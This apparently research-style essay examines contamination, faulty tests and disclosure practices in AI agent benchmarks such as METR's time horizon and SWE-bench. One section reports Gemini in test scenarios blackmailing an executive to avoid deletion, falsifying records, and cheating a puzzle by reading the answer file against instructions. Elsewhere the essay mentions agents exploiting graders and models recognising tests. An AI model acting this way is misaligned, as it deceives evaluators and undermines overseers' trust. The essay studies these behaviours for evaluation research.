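Kwa also counted two tasks labelled `semi_private`, for a total of 91. Of these, 57 (63%) had at least a public problem, and 35 (38%) had a public solution. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reached similar proportions by matching families of tasks to the labels in the HCAST paper. He argues that exposure inflated models' performance unevenly, which makes it hard to know whether a success reflects real ability.

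These labels are hard to reconcile with the March 2026 note, in which METR describes all but 28 of the HCAST tasks as private in both prompt and solution. METR removed only 15 tasks when it enlarged the suite, so at least 42 of the 57 should still be there. METR may have relabelled some tasks, but more likely the note counts only tasks that METR has listed publicly, while the older labels also cover tasks built from material that was already online. In that case, the private-only horizons could still include derivative contamination, and their agreement with the full results is less reassuring.

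Even the strictest label means only that METR knows of no leak. abstractapplic, who wrote one of the fully private tasks, points out that METR would have had no way of knowing if he had reused the idea elsewhere, or if someone had then posted a summary of the solution.

### The forecast that moved to 2039

abstractapplic had reproduced METR's main result, that AI will be able to do month-long software tasks half the time before 2030 if the trend continues. When he kept only the fully private HCAST tasks, the date moved to mid-2039, or to mid-2032 if he also dropped every model older than GPT-4o. He wasn't sure whether this reflected real contamination or just a small sample.

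Megan Kinniment of METR replied that METR would have to rethink its suite and analysis if the results were that sensitive to privacy, but she suspected that abstractapplic's filter had caused the difference. By keeping only HCAST tasks, abstractapplic had also removed SWAA, which contains every task shorter than a minute. SWAA belonged in the private group because METR's researchers wrote its tasks and hadn't published them. Without those tasks, models from before 2023 fail everything and have no measurable horizon. Dropping those models leaves about two years of data instead of six, which makes the fitted trend much more sensitive to noise.

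Kwa estimated how much noise the filter added. Going from 170 tasks to 32 widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. Using a third of the date range multiplies the error on the slope by another three, for a total of 6.9. When he restored SWAA, the horizon doubled about every eight months, close to the original seven. When he left out both SWAA and RE-Bench and used only the trend since 2024, the 80% interval for reaching month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

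abstractapplic accepted the point about SWAA. He had also used a calendar month of 730 hours instead of a working month of 167, which made less difference. His corrected dates are mid-2030 using every model and mid-2029 using those since GPT-4o. These are half a year and two years later than the forecasts from the full set of tasks.

The 2039 forecast was an error, so it isn't evidence of contamination. But METR's reply doesn't show that contamination is harmless, because a 21-year interval is compatible with fast progress, slow progress and a large effect from contamination. Kwa himself wished he had 170 good private tasks.

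Kwa and colleagues avoided contamination in one test by having agents make repairs to METR's own unpublished code. The agents did about as well as their time horizon would predict if task length is measured by how long contractors took, but worse than predicted if it is measured by how long METR's staff took, who were 5 to 18 times faster. This suggests that memorised answers don't account for most of the measured ability, but the number of repairs was small.

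### Leaks and the rate of progress

If leaks multiplied every model's time horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Witkin and abstractapplic both doubt that the bias is uniform. A task first posted online in 2024 can't have helped a model trained in 2022, and each later model has had more chances to learn it.

Suppose the true horizon doubles every seven months, or 3.43 times in two years. If a leak multiplies the newest model's horizon by 2.1 but leaves the oldest model's unaffected, the measured horizon doubles 4.5 times in those two years, and the evaluator would report a doubling time of 5.3 months. The reported doubling time could instead be too long if the newest model could already do most of the leaked tasks.

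Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons grew much faster on a fully public suite. Among 2024 models, the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's own tasks. They attribute the difference to SWE-bench Verified's annotators underestimating how long the easiest tasks take, which makes weak models' horizons look too short and growth too fast. Growing exposure to SWE-bench would also make growth look too fast, and comparing the two doubling times can't separate these causes.

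### Practising for private tasks

Critics of the time horizon also object that developers can prepare for private tasks if they know the topics. Kwa and colleagues describe one eight-hour task in which the agent must speed up a program for testing stock trades by writing custom code for a graphics card, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement. A developer who reads this can commission hundreds of practice tasks in which an agent speeds up other programs the same way. This would be distributional contamination, which secrecy doesn't prevent. Because the suite has few long tasks, passing one or two more of them can noticeably lengthen the horizon.

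This can happen even if developers don't target METR's tasks. Customers want models that are good at software, security and machine learning, so companies train heavily on those subjects. The horizon then becomes a poor guide to work that developers haven't trained for.

Defenders of the measure reply that the trend doesn't rest on a few tasks, since it covers six years of models and also appears elsewhere. On its results page, METR cites follow-up work that found similar exponential growth in other domains, which makes it unlikely that practice on a few HCAST topics produced the whole trend. However, the length of the horizon varied a lot between domains, and METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar growth therefore doesn't make a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks a good estimate for any other kind of work.

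### Tests that favour an agent with prior knowledge

A capable agent that earns its score fairly can still score too low if the grader rejects correct work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
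|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the instructions don't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mention. An agent that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails before the tests check its work. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original repair fixed three faults. The tests check all three, but the instructions describe only one.

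Suppose two equally able agents each pass 90% of the 418 tasks where the audit found no fault, but only one of them saw the original repairs in training. Suppose also that this agent passes half of the 82 faulty tasks from memory, while the other passes 5% of them by luck.

| | Tasks with no fault found (418) | Faulty tasks (82) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed agent | 376 | 4 | 76% |
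| Exposed agent | 376 | 41 | 83% |
| Either agent, if every test were fair | 376 | 74 | 90% |

The exposed agent scores 7 points higher only because of memory. Yet its score is closer to what either agent could achieve with fair tests, because the faults lower the unexposed agent's score by even more. An evaluator who eliminates exposure but keeps the faulty tests will therefore underestimate every agent.

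GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score on the full suite of 500 tasks. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them, a Django task that needs a parameter called `edit_only`, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the other 30 it solved from memory. It may have guessed some of the required names from the project's conventions.

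The faults also limit how much genuine progress the benchmark can show. An agent that failed all 82 faulty tasks but passed every other task would score 83.6%. The best score was already close to that when OpenAI noted that it had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, which means it passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks on average. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict about some of them, since a flawed test can still accept many correct solutions. Otherwise, Mythos Preview either knew or guessed many details that the instructions leave out.

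### Excluding real successes

A memorisation screen can remove real successes along with remembered ones, which greatly shortens the measured horizon. In the earlier example, the agent passes 45% of the eight-hour tasks, including 90% of the quarter that the evaluator suspects it memorised. If she removes that quarter, the pass rate falls to 30% and the horizon, at the same slope, falls from 6.3 hours to 3.0. If the agent had solved those tasks without relying on memory, the original horizon was correct and the screen has roughly halved it.

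METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 using only private tasks was about seven hours. If the model's successes on the public RE-Bench tasks were real, as METR believes, this estimate understates its ability. METR kept the public tasks in its main result and published both figures.

Excluding flagged successes can also hide progress from one model to the next. When a new model passes an optimisation task that earlier models failed, and its developer has been working on that topic, a cautious evaluator is likely to flag the success. If she flags enough of these successes, the new model will look no better than the old one.

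### A leak can lower the horizon

Because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, a model that does better on short tasks can get a shorter estimated horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. Such failures are extremely unlikely under a logistic curve unless it is nearly flat, so fitting the curve to them flattens it. The flat curve then predicts a fairly high success rate on tasks longer than any in the suite. Without the easy failures, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

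A leak of easy tasks could also lower the measured horizon. Suppose an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 19 hours. If a leak raises the one-hour pass rate to 95%, the curve steepens from a slope of 0.33 to 0.85, and the horizon falls to about 11 hours. This happens only when the horizon lies beyond most of the data, as it increasingly does for the best models. METR found a substantial fall only for Opus 4.6.

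### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure an agent's time horizon well only if the agent passes some tasks and fails others. In January 2026, METR reported that the latest models could already do nearly all the tasks in its enlarged suite. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. After adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

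With so few long tasks, one leak can outweigh a large real improvement. At a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon passes about 37% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon passes about 66%. If the suite had five such tasks, the first agent would pass 1.8 of them on average and the second 3.3. On those tasks alone, leaking two to the weaker agent could make its horizon look four times as long as it is, so that the stronger agent would look no better.

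Contamination in an old model can also hide a new model's progress. The agent in the example had its measured horizon rise from 3.0 hours to 6.3 because it had already seen a quarter of the eight-hour tasks. If its successor has seen none of the eight-hour tasks but can do 45% of them, the evaluator will measure 6.3 hours again and report no change, although ability has more than doubled.

METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people much longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs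 useful. A task like this should be harder to contaminate because it has no single answer that could leak, but people have to grade every attempt.

### Do models learn to recognise tests?

A model that has read many evaluation tasks, or articles about them, might learn to recognise tests and behave differently when tested. If it held back on tests of dangerous abilities, contamination would make it look less autonomous than it is. This is a conjecture, and it depends on both exposure helping models recognise tests and that recognition changing what they do.

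Some evidence supports the second part. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* examines Gemini in three sets of scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically, for example by falsifying patient records before an audit or blackmailing an executive who is about to delete it. An automated judge read Gemini's full reasoning and marked the runs in which it clearly considered the scenario artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in those runs as it did overall.

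The effect seemed to depend on how Gemini interpreted the scenario. It acted unethically less often when it treated the scenario as a possible trap or safety test, and more often when it treated it as a puzzle or a role in a story. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of cause, but they cite experiments in which suppressing Claude's tendency to mention that it was being tested increased its misbehaviour. Those experiments are better evidence of cause because the experimenters intervened, although such interventions can have side effects.

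One of the scenarios also involves run-time leakage, because the answer is stored in a file the agent can open. The agent has 15 attempts to guess a secret number between 1 and 1,024, and 30% of the "higher" or "lower" replies are wrong. Each reply carries at most about 0.12 bits of information, and identifying the number takes 10 bits, so an honest agent will usually fail. The instructions forbade cheating, but Gemini frequently read the file or got around the puzzle some other way, even when it could give up without penalty. On a capability test, this behaviour would inflate the score, so recognising a test doesn't always lower measured autonomy.

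The evidence for the first part of the conjecture, that exposure helps models recognise tests, is very weak. Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce BIG-bench's canary string, but so could Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 handled the DeepMind team's scenarios as intended. In one run, Gemini reasoned that scenarios like the blackmail one are usually meant to get an AI to blackmail someone, as if it had read about such tests. It could also have worked this out from the scenario itself, which would look suspicious even to someone who had never seen a benchmark. The scenario includes an affair, a deadline of a few minutes and a chief executive who can't be reached because he is on a plane.

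Training on puzzles with automatic rewards could also explain why Gemini so often interprets situations as puzzles, even if its training data contained no evaluation material. To test the conjecture, a developer could train two copies of a model, including descriptions of evaluations in the data for only one, and compare how often each recognises new tests. The developer would also have to compare the models' scores on ordinary capability tasks, because the DeepMind team measured whether Gemini behaved ethically, not whether it hid its capabilities.

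## What to publish and what to withhold

Disputes about measurements of agents' autonomy would be easier to settle if evaluators published all their tasks. Anyone could then rerun a model, look for unfair tests and check how long a task takes a person. But publishing a task gives it to crawlers, developers and agents with a web browser. Evaluators have to decide which parts of their suites to publish despite that risk, and how to make their results believable if they keep the rest secret.

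### What an audit of public tasks found

The best recent argument for publication is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to report scores on the suite's 731 public tasks instead of on SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the advice that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

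An automated filter first checked each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 twice. In one review, AI agents explored each task's environment, ran its tests and studied why models had failed. After several passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the suite). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

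Some tests required details that the instructions left out, and some instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lax and passed incomplete work. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, while the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

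Faults like these can raise or lower a score. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the agent-assisted review kept only 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests account for at most 30 of those. It passed the others by luck, from memory or by finding the fix, unless the reviewers were too strict.

The audit's reviewers did not check the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so nobody knows how many faults the filter missed. Reviewers may also find faults more readily when they see only flagged tasks. Including some unflagged tasks would have tested for both problems. Scale's revised public set has 642 tasks, only 89 fewer than the original, so Scale must have repaired or replaced many of the tasks that OpenAI called broken, or disagreed that they were broken. Because the original tasks are public, anyone can check whether a particular task is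 broken.

Publishing the tasks let people find the faults, but didn't lead to quick action. The day after OpenAI's February recommendation, an independent programmer reviewed 100 random tasks and found many tests that barely checked the required behaviour. OpenAI took another five months to withdraw the recommendation.

Other people can also rerun a public suite under conditions they control, as CAIS did with SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page documents a rerun with no network access and with any version history later than each bug report removed. Epoch numbers each version of its setup and logs what changed, which helps readers tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a change in the test.

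### Who could have found these faults in a private suite?

Scale also keeps 276 commercial tasks and 858 held-out tasks private. If faults are as common in these as in the public tasks, 76 to 94 of the commercial tasks and 235 to 293 of the held-out ones are broken. Only Scale and the people it chooses can check. A company whose model is evaluated on these tasks doesn't see the hidden tests, so it can't tell whether a failure was fair.

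Scale could pay for the same kind of review. If five engineers each reviewed all 286 tasks, that would be 1,430 reviews. At an hour per review, this is about 36 weeks of work for one person. A large company can afford that, but an evaluator has less reason to search hard for mistakes that nobody else can see.

The people who write private tasks could provide another check. abstractapplic, who wrote one for METR, noticed that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of his task and 10 for the hard version. Nobody had completed the task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester he had recruited. METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. He doesn't trust the estimate, although he believes the tester was honest.

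He could raise this because METR publishes data about its private tasks, including their estimated lengths. He also found that dropping every task whose length was only estimated barely changed METR's main trend. METR's staff used the same data to trace the error in his 2039 forecast.

Published results also let people debate the statistics. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), several reasonable ways of fitting the success curve gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. An outside analyst, Gus Hamilton, had already tried one of these curves on METR's data. Neither analysis required publishing any tasks. Such analysis can't reveal an unfair test, though, because a wrongly failed attempt looks like any other failure in a table of results.

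### What publication costs

Models have recited solutions from SWE-bench Verified, so the risk to public tasks is real, and replacing those tasks is expensive. Thomas Kwa wrote in reply to abstractapplic that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, and more on tasks and the systems to run them.

Publishing the code that builds a suite can expose its answers even if the code doesn't contain them. During the hacking evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked out within hours how the benchmark generated each task's secret string, which let them produce the answer to any task. Angulo and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the published code is enough to derive the strings. The benchmark's developers could have avoided this by making each string depend on a random key they kept private.

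An outsider needs the tests and the reference solution to show that a test in an agent suite is unfair, but those files would also help an agent most. Developers can still overfit to a private suite by testing on it repeatedly, but I don't think publishing everything at once is a good answer. An evaluator would do better to publish enough for outsiders to judge how well she builds tasks, and keep private the tasks that produce her main score.

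### Ways to release part of a suite

| What the evaluator does | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes descriptions without code | Copying of instructions, tests and solutions | Developers can practise on the same topics, and outsiders can't check the tests |
| Publishes a sample of complete tasks | Exposure of the other tasks | The sample may leak, and outsiders may miss rare faults |
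| Withholds the solutions | Copying of her answers | Other people can solve the tasks and post their work |
| Puts the files in a password-protected archive | Automatic collection of readable text | Anyone can unpack and repost them, and an agent with web access can download them |
| Adds a licence that forbids training | Use by companies that follow it | She may be unable to detect or prove a breach |
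| Gives access on request | Anonymous copying | Any recipient can leak the tasks, and she chooses her own critics |
| Publishes everything after retirement | Leaks from publication while the suite is in use | Outsiders find faults after people have relied on the scores |

METR combines several of these measures. In *Bounty*, its call for new tasks, METR asked contributors to keep instructions and solutions off the public web and to turn off their ChatGPT history while they worked. Leaks through contributors are easy to overlook, because someone who asks a chatbot to debug a private task has sent it to a company before the evaluator receives it.

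METR also describes its private tasks in general terms. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this already makes the time horizon easy to game, because the topic of every task is public and only 14 tasks are in the one-to-four-hour range. But readers need to know what a suite tests. Publishing the number of tasks of each length and broad type would tell them most of this without listing each topic.

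Other researchers have made good use of the tasks METR publishes. Its HCAST suite has 189 tasks in 78 families, and the public part covers 11 families. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, used these public tasks and METR's estimates of how long they take people. Those estimates range from 1 to 450 minutes, so outsiders can't use the public tasks to examine the longest HCAST tasks, which affect the newest models' time horizons most.

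For RE-Bench, METR publishes the instructions but compresses the solutions into zip files so that crawlers don't read them. In the discussion with abstractapplic, Megan Kinniment of METR asked users not to train on the tasks, except to develop or run evaluations of dangerous capabilities. She also asked them to tell METR if they see uncompressed solutions online, which is sensible because METR can't watch the whole web itself.

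So far, publishing these tasks seems to have done little harm. Most models' 50% horizons barely change when these tasks are excluded, and the larger drop for Claude Opus 4.6 probably has another cause.

### Passwords and licences

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends putting test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password beside it. A crawler that collects text from billions of pages is unlikely to find the password and use it. The paper warns against relying on compression alone because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically. If METR's zip files have no password, adding one would be an easy improvement. OpenAI also recommended password protection in February 2026, together with strict filtering for canary strings.

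Jacovi and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants clean tests. Their method doesn't stop a developer who unpacks the archive on purpose, and one careless user can undo the protection for everyone by reposting the files in plain text.

To discourage reposting, they suggested a licence that forbids people to distribute adapted versions. They acknowledged that decrypting a file may not count as adapting it, so the licence is more of a request than a legal barrier. It would also be a poor choice for agent suites, which often need repair, because outsiders would need permission to publish a corrected version. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a cleaned-up selection from an older suite. They also mentioned an alternative that suits agent suites better, a licence that allows adapted versions but forbids training and requires anyone who shares the files to encrypt them.

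"Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text" advises researchers to refuse to test closed models until companies offer a way to exclude test data from training. An evaluator whose job is to measure those models can't refuse for long, but she can insist on an agreement to exclude her data before she sends any.

Another option is to keep the answers on a server that does the grading, but this discourages users. Across five datasets with this arrangement, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers cited the dataset but used its public development questions and never submitted results to its leaderboard. Running an agent suite is more work than submitting a list of answers, so its users may be even less willing to go through a server.

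### Checking a score on secret tasks

An evaluator can prove that she didn't change her tasks after seeing the results by publishing a cryptographic hash of her suite before the first test. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single character of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same one. When she releases the tasks, anyone can recompute the hash and check that she hasn't dropped a task or rewritten a grader.

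Anyone who publishes hashes of private tasks should add a long random number to each task before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspects that a task comes from a particular public bug could build the likely task file and check whether its hash matches.

An evaluator who wants to reveal only a few tasks can hash each task with its own random number, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For 200 tasks it has eight levels, so she can prove that a task belonged to the suite by releasing the task, its random number and at most eight other hashes.

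After an evaluator publishes the final hash, she can use a public lottery to choose which tasks to reveal, so that she can't pick her best ones. If 60 of 200 tasks are broken, a random draw of 20 will miss all the broken ones less than once in a thousand times. If only 10 are broken, it will miss them all about a third of the time. Each task she reveals also stops being part of the private set.

The hash can't show that the tasks are fair or that she reported the score honestly, but an outside auditor can check both. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm companies' claims about their models. An evaluator with a private suite could likewise hire someone to read her tasks, rerun her graders and compare the transcripts with the reported passes.

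Reading transcripts can greatly change a result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the grader or the task. An auditor who saw only passes and fails would have had no reason to question the higher figure.

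She could also give the suite to a second evaluator, who would run the same model independently. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes something similar for tests that AI companies keep to themselves. Outside organisations would run them on many companies' models and publish the results while keeping the tests private. A second run can expose an unusual setup, such as an internet connection that should have been off. But it will repeat any fault in the tasks, and another organisation will have a copy that could leak.

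Protected hardware could also confirm where a score came from by signing a statement that includes the score and the hashes of the suite and the model. Outsiders would then know that the model got that score on the tasks the evaluator had committed to, as long as nobody had broken into the hardware. A faulty test would still produce a wrong score, so the evaluator needs the auditor as well.

### What evaluators disclose now

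Secret tasks are easier to accept if the evaluator explains everything else about the test, but most evaluators explain very little. In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents (12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports). For the first capability score in each document, the coders recorded whether the text explained how the evaluator had obtained it. The rates below cover the 38 documents left after exclusions.

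| What the document should explain | Fully explained | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for separate groups of tasks | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Whether others can generate new tasks | 11% | 50% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination (21 documents where it could occur) | 5% | 38% |

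No document addressed all five types of contamination. The elicitation budget, meaning what the evaluator allowed the agent, including its software, computing budget and number of attempts, can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with gains continuing at the higher limit.

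The 13% figure depends on a strict definition, since 92% of the documents gave at least some of this information. For full marks, a document had to identify the agent's software and give at least two of four further details, so it could pass without stating the computing budget. Using the first score is also harsh on system cards, because a card may cover dozens of tests and explain a later one properly. None of the 12 system cards got full marks on any row of the table.

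The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Averaged over the eight questions, observed agreement was 0.759 and expected agreement was 0.693, which gives a kappa of about 0.21, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For single questions, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.35. When one coder coded some documents a second time, the two attempts agreed with a kappa of 0.84.

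Some of the low agreement values are less worrying than they look. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination 79% of the time, but almost every code was zero, so chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. The coding of acquired contamination is a real problem, because the coders agreed on only 55% of documents and often differed over whether it could have occurred at all. An author who had not coded any documents settled the disputes before the team calculated the rates. The finding that disclosure is poor seems safe, but another pair of coders could easily have produced different percentages.

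### A form for each score

Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields, which the evaluator would attach to every score she publishes:

1. **Groups of tasks.** She gives separate scores for groups such as short and long tasks, with the number of tasks in each and a margin of error.
2. **Elicitation budget.** She identifies the agent's software and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how she combined them.
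3. **Contamination controls.** For each of the five types she enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
4. **Regeneration.** She states whether anyone else can generate fresh tasks by the same procedure.

An evaluator who enters "unknown" should say whether nobody outside the developer could know, she didn't check, or she is keeping the answer confidential. "Unknown" is often the only honest entry for a closed model's training data, but an evaluator who didn't read her own transcripts could have done so.

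The form is easy to fill in too generously. In one of the paper's examples, a record marks acquired contamination as controlled because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. Nobody had monitored whether the agent stayed inside its environment, so by the paper's rule the entry should be "unknown". The form also can't prevent false entries, and nobody has yet studied how well evaluators fill it in or whether readers understand it.

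OpenAI's playbook, from May 2026, asks for much of the same information. Reports should state what claim the test supports, which system the evaluator tested, what tools and budget the system had, how the evaluator looked for problems such as contamination and broken tasks, and how confirmed problems changed the score. On contamination, OpenAI recommends using private or new tasks where possible and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats the main points and presents them as a basis for future standards.

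OpenAI allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, but an evaluator with a private suite needs very few of them, because she can disclose the agent's software, budget, network settings and number of attempts without revealing any tasks.

Governments have mostly offered advice. CAISI's recommendations on preventing leaks during a run are voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which is also guidance for evaluators, not law. The European Union does require developers to summarise their training data, but the form has no question about whether they removed evaluation tasks.

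### A release plan for 200 tasks

Suppose the evaluator has written 200 new tasks, five for each of 40 codebases. She assigns whole codebases to three groups by lottery.

| Group | Tasks | Who receives them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40 | Anyone | Reruns and finding faults |
| Private | 120 | Tested models, an auditor and a second evaluator | The main score |
| Reserve | 40 | Nobody outside her team until she needs them | Retests and replacements |

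She then works through these steps:

1. Before any test, two engineers who didn't write the tasks review each one. That makes 400 reviews, and a third engineer settles disagreements.
2. She adds a random number to each task, builds the hash tree and publishes the final hash.
3. She publishes the public tasks, including tests and solutions, in an archive with the password beside it. Every file has a canary string. The licence allows repairs but forbids training and unencrypted copies. For the other 160 tasks she publishes only how many there are of each length and broad type.
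4. She tests closed models only under an agreement that the company won't keep the traffic, and publishes the private score with the four-field form.
5. The auditor reads all 120 private tasks and a sample of transcripts. The second evaluator reruns one of the models.
6. After two years, or sooner if answers appear online, she retires the private tasks and publishes them with their random numbers and the result for every task. The reserve tasks and newly written ones take their place.

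Until then, she publishes the number of passes for each range of task lengths but not the result for each task. With the individual results, a company that had secretly kept its agent's transcripts could pick out the correct solutions. Outsiders can't redo her analysis until she releases those results, which is a drawback of the plan.

Her score is also less precise. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 9 points with 120 tasks, compared with 7 points with all 200. The public tasks won't help her detect leaks, because the gap between public and private scores would have to reach about 18 points to be significant.

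A suite's maintainer can use the public tasks to estimate how many private tasks are faulty. Suppose outsiders show that 10 of the 40 public tasks are broken. Because the public tasks were chosen at random, she can expect about 30 of the 120 private tasks to be broken too. The number is probably between 11 and 49, though the range is wider if faults cluster by codebase. She asks her auditor to recheck the private tasks without telling him which ones each model passed, and he finds 30 with similar faults.

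One agent had passed 65 of the 120 tasks (54%), including 5 of the 30 broken ones. Without the broken tasks, its score is 60 out of 90 (67%). She publishes both figures immediately. When she retires the suite, anyone can check the tasks against the hash and decide whether the auditor was right to exclude the 30.
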